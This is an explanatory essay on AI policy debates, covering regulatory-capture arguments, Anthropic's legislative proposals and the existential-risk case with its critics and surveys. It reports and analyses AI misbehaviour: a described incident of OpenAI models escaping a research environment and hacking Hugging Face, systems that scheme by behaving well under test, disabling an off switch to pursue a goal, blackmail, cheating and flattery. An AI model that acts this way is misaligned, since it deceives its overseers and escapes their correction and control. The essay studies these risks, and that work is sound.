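The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Congress tightened the rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market by asking for more evidence. Since 1962 manufacturers have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, which takes years.

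To estimate the deaths caused by a delay in approving a drug, economists typically multiply the lives the drug saves each year by the years American patients went without it. Dale Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that FDA delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. He thought the FDA's extra strictness, compared with foreign regulators, prevented only 5,000 to 10,000 casualties over the same period.

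The heart drug practolol shows how such estimates can go wrong. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its British maker then withdrew the tablets from general use because they had damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. Other drugs of the same type did save lives after heart attacks, so Wardell was right that delay caused deaths, but he had picked the wrong drug. An estimate based only on drugs that turned out well leaves out those that looked just as promising but turned out badly. It also relies on clinical trials to establish how many lives a drug saves, and companies run many of those trials because regulators require them.

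Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, valued the faster approvals at the equivalent of up to 310,000 years of life. They reached that figure by converting economic benefits into years of life, not by counting patients. They estimated that drugs the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

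The FDA became faster while keeping its power to refuse approval. That supports the accelerationist complaint about delay much more than it supports abolishing approval. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), an essay by a16z's head of government affairs, uses medical trials as a model of the freedom to experiment that startups should have, even though a drug company needs the FDA's permission to begin one.

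### Baptists and bootleggers

The second argument is about who benefits from regulation. Andreessen takes it from a model that the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983, which uses the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers also liked the bans, because they profited when the legal shops were closed.

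In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation shut out startups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. On a podcast in July 2023 he said that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel", which would require every AI business to employ many lawyers (Fortune (2023)).

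If a rule costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with $7 billion in revenue spends about 0.03% of that revenue on compliance, but a startup with $4 million spends half. Investors will notice this before they fund the startup, so some companies that would have competed with the larger developers will never get started.

Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis. The largest banks then grew larger, and McCune adds that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since. These facts don't show how much the law contributed, because the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s.

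A stronger example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) notes that the board approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years. Political scientists call this *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. McCune oddly cites the 1938 law behind that system as a late remedy for a patchwork of aviation rules. But regulating competition is different from regulating safety. After Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, new airlines entered the market even though every aircraft still needed a safety certificate.

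Kahn makes a similar point with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them, although a sandwich shop there faces more rules than federal law imposes on Anthropic or OpenAI. Large chains probably find compliance easier, but small restaurants survive. Whether a rule keeps small firms out of a market depends on how much compliance costs, who is exempt and who can refuse permission.

The model is also no help in judging whether the Baptists are right, since alcohol was harmful whether or not bootleggers profited from a ban. Andreessen accepts that motives do not settle the question, but then extends the bootlegger label to people whom universities and think tanks pay to study AI risk. If a salary makes these researchers' opinions suspect, a financial stake in AI should make an investor's opinions suspect too. The critic Alan Jacobs also pointed out that a link in Andreessen's essay,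 supposedly to people paid to attack AI, leads to Stanford researchers who had found many benefits as well as some dangers.

### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made this argument against Anthropic. He was replying on X to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", in a passage quoted by 404 Media. Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

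The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, and he compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He wanted modest openness now so that AI would not suffer the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that nuclear power had. Like Andreessen, he thinks nuclear regulation went badly, but he concludes that an industry without sensible early rules will get worse ones after an accident. American regulators did add many requirements after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

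Amodei replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because the proposal offered no federal standard to replace them. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, since tens of thousands of them were its customers.

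That last reply is only a partial answer, because Anthropic could help startups that build apps on Claude, which are its customers, while obstructing those that train their own large models, which are its competitors. The law's revenue exemption is better evidence, because it spared most of the young companies that Sacks said he was defending but not Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year. The law may still have cost Anthropic less than it cost its largest rivals, because Anthropic already published a safety policy.

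The rest of the industry did not behave like a cartel either. An a16z speaker in StationLM's transcript recalls that in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to Congress and Microsoft's Brad Smith talked about licensing AI. But when SB 53 came up, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, and OpenAI said only afterwards that it could "live with it". If the law had favored large incumbents, more of them should have wanted it. One company also cannot be mainly responsible for the more than 1,000 bills that McCune counts across Congress and all 50 states.

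Anthropic's proposals in 2026 went much further. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for giving the government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted existing state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. OpenAI had published a plan eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

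Companies would have reason to capture an agency with that power, whatever Anthropic's motives. Sacks, who had left the White House by August, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval. Amodei told critics that Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones, with exemptions based on revenue, training costs or model capability.

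In October 2026 Sacks objected more specifically that a bill Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress and would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). That is a tenth of the interim threshold in Biden's 2023 order. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more startups. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies. An exemption like the one in SB 53, or a threshold that rises over time, would address much of his objection.

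People who are not accelerationists also fear regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, warned in September 2026 that the safety rules both companies favoured could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning carries some weight because he is an Anthropic investor and would profit from an oligopoly that included the company.

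Anthropic's lobbying record gives little support to the charge Sacks made in 2025, since the company backed a disclosure law that applied mainly to itself and its largest rivals. His warning about the 2026 proposals is stronger, because it depends on what a future agency could do rather than on Anthropic's hidden motives.

### Power in few hands

Andreessen also fears what governments would do with control over AI. In the essay on a16z's site, he predicts that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever decides what it may say will have enormous influence. He draws on his experience of social media, where he believes rules against the worst content, such as hate speech, led to ever broader demands for censorship. He adds that stopping AI altogether would require a government to monitor every computer.

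Sacks turned this into a slogan in August 2026, when he said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". The risk he describes could arise without a conspiracy, because an agency that can refuse to approve a model on safety grounds can also ask for other changes while the developer waits, including changes to what the model tells people about politics. A developer with a costly product ready for release has a strong incentive to agree.

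But officials can have this kind of power without a licensing law. Kahn notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Techdirt describes complaints that the White House has kept the criteria of its testing framework secret, which some critics expect to favour larger companies. Published rules and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than informal dealings with a few laboratories do.

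Markets can concentrate power too. Amodei thinks AI naturally tends to do so because training and running powerful models takes so much computing, and he says open models only partly solve the problem because they need computing as well. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that governments may entrench the dominant companies by waiting too long to act, and recommends more competition among computing providers. Andreessen's firm, a16z, partly agrees, and in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* it proposes a public institute that would give startups and researchers access to computing and data. So the fear of concentrated power is a good reason to oppose a badly designed licence, but not to leave the market alone.

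### Learning from use

Instead of licensing, accelerationists would let people use AI and punish those who misuse it. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025), a16z's head of AI policy, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but it does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Perault notes that Congress likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and regulated what people did with them. McCune calls for "permissionless innovation", under which new products are legal unless regulators can show that a restriction is necessary. Sacks would rely on product liability, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

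The accelerationist case is strong for most uses of AI. A medical chatbot might give bad advice about a rare combination of drugs. Testers might never think to ask about that combination, but with millions of users someone soon will, and the developer can then correct the model within days. Requiring a licence for every such product would delay the good ones and might still miss the fault. The same applies to hiring tools, coding assistants and most of what startups make.

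Correcting harms as they arise works because somebody notices the harm, finds its cause and fixes it before it spreads too far. Some AI harms could not be corrected this way. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, as Andreessen points out, but prosecuting the maker after an epidemic would not undo the deaths. He also wants governments to prevent such harms by using AI for biological and cyber defence, which could help a great deal if the defences are ready in time.

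Andreessen is confident that nothing worse can happen because he thinks AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. But a system does not have to be alive to do something its developer did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. No customer had misused the models, so a law about misuse would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and added safeguards. Accelerationists recommend learning from mistakes in this way, which was possible here because the damage was limited.

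Andreessen's firm, a16z, has since suggested in its roadmap that a federal office test whether AI can be used in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and whether it can evade human control. The firm wants the results used to decide which restrictions are justified, while Amodei would let the government use them to stop a release. a16z also argues that AI creates no new net risk in cyberspace because it strengthens both attackers and defenders. That does not follow, since one side may gain more than the other.

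## The case for treating AI as an existential risk

Andreessen is confident that AI will not turn on people because it has no goals. Existential-risk researchers reply that a machine doesn't need feelings or malice to be dangerous. A chess program takes its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win, even though it feels no hatred.

People who consider AI an existential risk argue that developers can build systems more capable than people at most tasks, but that training doesn't reliably give those systems the goals their developers intended. Most goals, they say, would give a capable system reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, and high intelligence would not by itself give it good values. If a system did end up with the wrong goals, people might be unable to correct it afterwards, and competition pushes companies to take that risk.

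The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the middle part of the argument between 2007 and 2012, before modern chatbots existed. The argument's most extreme form is in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that MIRI announced a new strategy called "death with dignity" on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as a joke.

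### Systems more capable than people

MIRI's *The Problem* begins by claiming that human ability is not a natural limit for AI. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest Go professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but a company can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

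Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at work that is harder to score. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that progress will not stop for long at the level of the best scientists.

MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans. They would do about two centuries of thinking each week, but they would not get two centuries of results, because experiments such as growing cell cultures would still take as long as they do now. MIRI accepts that this would slow them down, but expects them to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap tests because every real trial is expensive. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI about as clever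 as a "moderately genius human" could defeat humanity, since it could copy itself immediately and would never need to rest.

### What training leaves inside a system

A developer starts with billions of random weights, and an automatic process repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to make good answers more likely. The resulting model may work very well without anyone knowing what it is trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant, which a gardener can do without understanding DNA.

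The book's website illustrates the danger with an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI might come to favour red barns, or it might favour bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner. Each of these preferences produces a red barn during training, but they would lead to very different results in a system with the power to rearrange its surroundings.

Their main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. It gave people drives that used to lead to descendants, such as a taste for sugar, rather than a strong wish to have as many descendants as possible. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Sperm banks gave men the chance to have hundreds of children, but few men tried to donate.

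MIRI divides the alignment problem in two. *Outer alignment* means choosing a goal that would be safe if a system pursued it with great skill. *Inner alignment* means getting the system to adopt any chosen goal. MIRI regards inner alignment as more basic, because training can reward only what a system does, and many motives can lead to the same behaviour.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a wrong goal could be harmful even if it was dull. He thought that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep others from changing their goals. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

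Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but people with very different aims in life file one, because it keeps them out of trouble. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five:

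- staying in existence
- keeping its final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- improving its technology
- acquiring resources.

Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It can produce a trillion digits a year for ten years, but there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off after the first year. Its expected output is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1, or 7.3 trillion digits. If it disables the switch, its expected output rises to 10 trillion. Its goal therefore gives it a reason to disable the switch and no reason not to, even if it has no fear of death.

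Giving a system a modest goal does not necessarily limit the resources it uses. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep using resources to check and recheck the count, unless it has something better to do or checking has a downside.

He also gives exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of a trading partner. One that faces equally powerful rivals, or has no easy way to expand, might not find more resources worth the effort. The pi example assumes a goal that extends years into the future, and a system that answers one question and stops has much less to gain from avoiding shutdown. MIRI replies that companies are deliberately building systems for long tasks, where success depends on getting past obstacles. A customer wants an agent that persists when a website fails to load, and such an agent could treat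 a person trying to stop it as another obstacle.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. In his view, a very intelligent being would not necessarily be wise, although many people expect it to be.

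Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. But the man could still be excellent at planning, so his preference would not make him unintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Bostrom answers the objection that moral facts exist and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them and act on them. He argues that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp such facts or be moved by them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

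The orthogonality thesis and Armstrong's version of it concern what is possible, and neither shows that a malign superintelligence is likely. The argument that one is likely has to rest on the claims about training.

### One attempt, made in a race

Engineers usually make technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks this stops working once an AI system is powerful enough to win a conflict with humanity, because humanity might not survive a failure. Earlier tests might not reveal bad goals, since a system that had them would do best to behave well until it had that power. MIRI compares these tests to judging how someone would use great power by observing them play a board game when they know they are being watched.

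Competition makes laboratories more likely to build superintelligence. A laboratory might think its own system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a rival's 20%. If the rival will go ahead regardless, building first seems to halve the risk. The rival may make the same calculation with the numbers reversed. Both would prefer that nobody built it, but neither gains much by stopping alone. This helps explain how the head of a laboratory can sincerely warn of extinction and keep building, as Dario Amodei did for years before his September 2026 call to slow down.

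The argument depends on all six of its parts being true, so modest doubts about each one compound. A person who gives each part an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 26% chance. At 60% each, the result is under 5%. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response, which would require an average of more than 98% per part. Multiplying in this way can understate the danger, because it counts only one route to catastrophe.

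### Counting goals

MIRI's confidence rests partly on the idea that most possible goals would be bad for people, so a goal that training picks more or less blindly will probably be bad too. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against this kind of reasoning. They focus on *scheming*, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other ends later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that far more goals are compatible with scheming than with sincere good behaviour, and that this is a reason to expect schemers.

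Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion elsewhere. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems, and it learned to solve new ones. Counting would have predicted that it would memorise its examples and fail on everything else, because vastly more functions give the right answers on those 992 problems and nonsense on the rest than add correctly throughout. Training favours some solutions very strongly, so counting them is little help in predicting which one it will find.

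They also doubt that a system has an inner goal separate from its behaviour. They think it learns many habits that suit different situations, and that people use "goal" as a label to summarise those habits. They put the chance of scheming arising by itself at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

Steven Byrnes replied in a comment that the essay had counted the wrong things. A program that memorises its examples has to store 992 answers, whereas a program that adds needs only a short rule and can fill its remaining space with anything. Many more programs of a given size therefore add correctly than memorise, and a proper count predicts what the network did. He argued that goals are different, because a system that understands its situation could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. He agreed that counting proves very little about systems that cannot plan in this way.

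Another commenter cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Training had produced an unintended goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but once the researchers knew what to vary, they fixed the problem by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels.

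*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show that a count of possible AI goals depends on how someone divides them up. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is one third if "random" means picking two points on the edge, one half if it means picking a point along a radius, and one quarter if it means picking the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle. The essay treats this as a reason for deep uncertainty, not for confident optimism or pessimism. On that reading, the counting argument can't support odds of 90%, but its failure doesn't bring them down to 0.1% either.

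### Evolution, evidence and repair

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the book more broadly. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training because it can change only genes, which shape a brain indirectly and contain nothing a person learns during life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think this is closer to how a child learns, and that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

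This weakens the analogy a good deal, but the problem remains. Training controls the weights, but it adjusts them according to the behaviour they produce, so it cannot directly reward a motive. Upbringing also does not guarantee how people will act once they have far more power than anyone around them.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that the theory fits any observation, since a friendly chatbot can be said to be pretending and a misbehaving one to be showing its real motives. They note that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, is very human and gives little support to a theory of alien motives. One reader replied that a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, since people want different things and are often selfish. That is a fair answer to the point about alien motives, but it doesn't address the complaint that the theory can't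 be tested. A theory that expects dangerous systems to behave well until they can win needs to make some prediction that could be proved wrong before then.

The strongest objection Barnett and colleagues raise to very high odds of catastrophe is that developers could have time to fix problems as they appear. They doubt that there will be a sharp line between harmless systems and unstoppable ones. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but could not conquer the world. In their view, AI systems might spend years in a similar position, able to cause visible trouble but not to take over, and developers could learn from each failure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about enslaved dragons that turn on their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow.

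The dragon story assumes that the dragons hide their intentions until they are grown. If some AI systems try to deceive people too early or do it badly, developers will get warnings. But developers who train away each deception they catch may also be selecting for deceptions they can't catch. Slow progress improves the odds that every important fault will show up in time, but doesn't guarantee it.

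Some critics hope that a superintelligence would find people worth keeping because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that this did not save the horses that cars replaced, because their owners were better off without them. But horses never owned property or had courts to protect it, so the comparison assumes that people would already have lost the power to enforce their rights.

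### Whether greater intelligence deserves to succeed us

A follower of e/acc can accept all six parts and still deny that the result would be bad. Verdon and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biology, and Verdon has called civilisation's total intelligence "the ultimate good". If that is right, a greater intelligence might deserve to succeed us, and trying to stop it would be a kind of loyalty to our own species.

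The main reply is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, kindness or a love of art. Its only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. A system that covered the galaxy with computers for that purpose would be enormously intelligent and would capture a great deal of energy, so it would do well by Verdon's standards, but few people would regard it as a worthy heir.

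The e/acc position is more attractive if AI successors would have rich lives and good values. But if those qualities make the successors worthy, people would want to make sure of them before giving up control, which is close to what alignment researchers are trying to do. Even an admirable successor would have no right to kill the people already here, just as children who surpass their parents, as the parents may have hoped, have no right to murder them.

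### Lower odds and the same alarm

Most of the prominent scientists who warn about AI are less certain than MIRI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said that if he were advising governments he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Jan Leike, while leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90%. These are rough judgements, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check them against.

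Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton, treats the problem as a scientific one of how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", through misalignment or misuse. His approach assumes that a solution exists and that researchers can find it. MIRI thinks the work could take several generations.

People can want action against a catastrophe even if they think it unlikely. Engineers who thought a dam had a 10% chance of collapsing onto a town would not wait for proof. A government can relax premature rules later, after some harm, but it cannot try again if it acts too late to prevent extinction. Starting early also matters because tests, inspectors and treaties take years to set up, and MIRI doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return as it approaches.

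This kind of reasoning can justify too much, because anyone can imagine a disaster, give it a tiny probability and demand unlimited sacrifice to prevent it. The argument is persuasive only when the danger is credible and the proposed measure would reduce it. Hinton's 10% estimate is far from tiny, but we can't infer from it whether a particular pause would lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged.

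Uncertainty also divides the movement over tactics. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who believe moderate demands keep them on good terms with governments and companies. MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious messages and may respond better to an unqualified one. Both sides sincerely hold their positions and also think their own message is better publicity.

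### Three public statements

The first major appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on March 22. Its signatories called for an immediate, public and verifiable pause of at least six months, by all key developers, in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If developers could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) confirmed that Bengio had signed. More than 31,000 people did so, including Elon Musk, but the leading laboratories kept training AI systems.

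On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It proposed no particular policy, which made it easier for the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign with Hinton and Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The statement is good evidence that alarm about AI had reached the top of the industry, but it gives legislators no guidance on what to do.

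The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 22, 2025, was much more demanding. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, and the total later passed 134,000.

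*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the scientists who signed the statement. Other signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, retired Admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, also released a US poll in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100%, which would count undecided respondents as opponents.

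Russell said the statement was not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the prohibition would be permanent if nobody could ever meet its two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, and the signatories did not say who would measure either.

### From disclosure to a worldwide ban

The measures that existential-risk researchers propose differ mainly in how much failure they assume the world can survive.

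| Measure | What it would do | Main weakness against an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Make developers publish safety plans and report dangers | A company can disclose a danger and carry on |
| Liability | Make developers pay for the harm they cause | Nobody can collect damages after extinction |
| Licensing | Let a government refuse permission to train or release a model | A system might pass its tests and behave differently later |
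| Conditional pause | Stop the most advanced work until it meets stated conditions | Somebody has to judge the conditions and bind rival developers |
| International ban | Forbid superintelligence everywhere | Governments that distrust each other have to enforce it |

Supporters often want several of these measures. Besides the pause, the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for liability, independent audits, new regulators and official tracking of large pools of computing power. The Future of Life Institute backed licensing in another open letter that October. Transparency is the least burdensome measure, and it makes sense even to someone who thinks disaster is unlikely, because it helps outsiders assess the risk. Licensing appeals more to people who think tests can reveal a dangerous model before its release.

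MIRI considers all the national measures inadequate by themselves. It argues that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it doesn't matter whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it, and that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. MIRI wants governments to begin with an "off switch". They would identify who is doing frontier work, track the specialised hardware, confine advanced AI to a limited number of monitored sites and agree on who could order a shutdown. MIRI hopes this will appeal to people who reject a full ban, since governments could also use the switch in a smaller emergency.

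Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Cold War and the protection of the ozone layer as evidence that countries can restrain themselves. The ozone treaty was an easier agreement because manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals they gave up. A country that gave up superintelligence might lose a decisive advantage, so it would need strong assurance that its rivals had given it up too.

Verdon and bayeslord's fear of centralised power applies to this plan more than to any other. MIRI proposes to monitor only large computing sites, which is much less intrusive than the universal surveillance bayeslord had in mind. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller machines the longer a ban lasted.

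## What the evidence says about catastrophic risk

How much inspection is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is. That likelihood can't be estimated from past cases, as it can for plane crashes, because no AI system has ever destroyed a civilisation. The evidence is therefore indirect, and consists mostly of forecasts, the behaviour of present systems and how fast they are improving.

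### What forecasters expect

In the largest survey of AI researchers, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues answered questions in late 2023. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave participants one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power:

| What the researchers had to estimate | Median | Mean |
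|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause it, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The answers are also inconsistent. Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI by any route, although the first cannot be more likely than the second, which includes it. Many of them probably had no settled number in mind before someone asked.

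The survey is three years old, and its participants thought very powerful systems were a long way off, giving a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. About 38% of them thought faster progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, and about 35% preferred slower progress.

Newer surveys are smaller and harder to generalise from. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the first question to an audience at Harvard. The mean answer was already 50.5% before the event, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend an event about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts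 were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments, or that people who already worry are more likely to read about them.

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 experts in the field who were concerned about AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The two groups read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the study.

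By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had changed its view much. They largely agreed about the technology, and both thought AI would very probably surpass people by the end of the century. Their estimates of the chance that AI would do humanity some kind of severe harm within a thousand years were also fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. They differed mainly in their starting assumptions. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before believing in something without precedent, while the concerned group thought building something smarter than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

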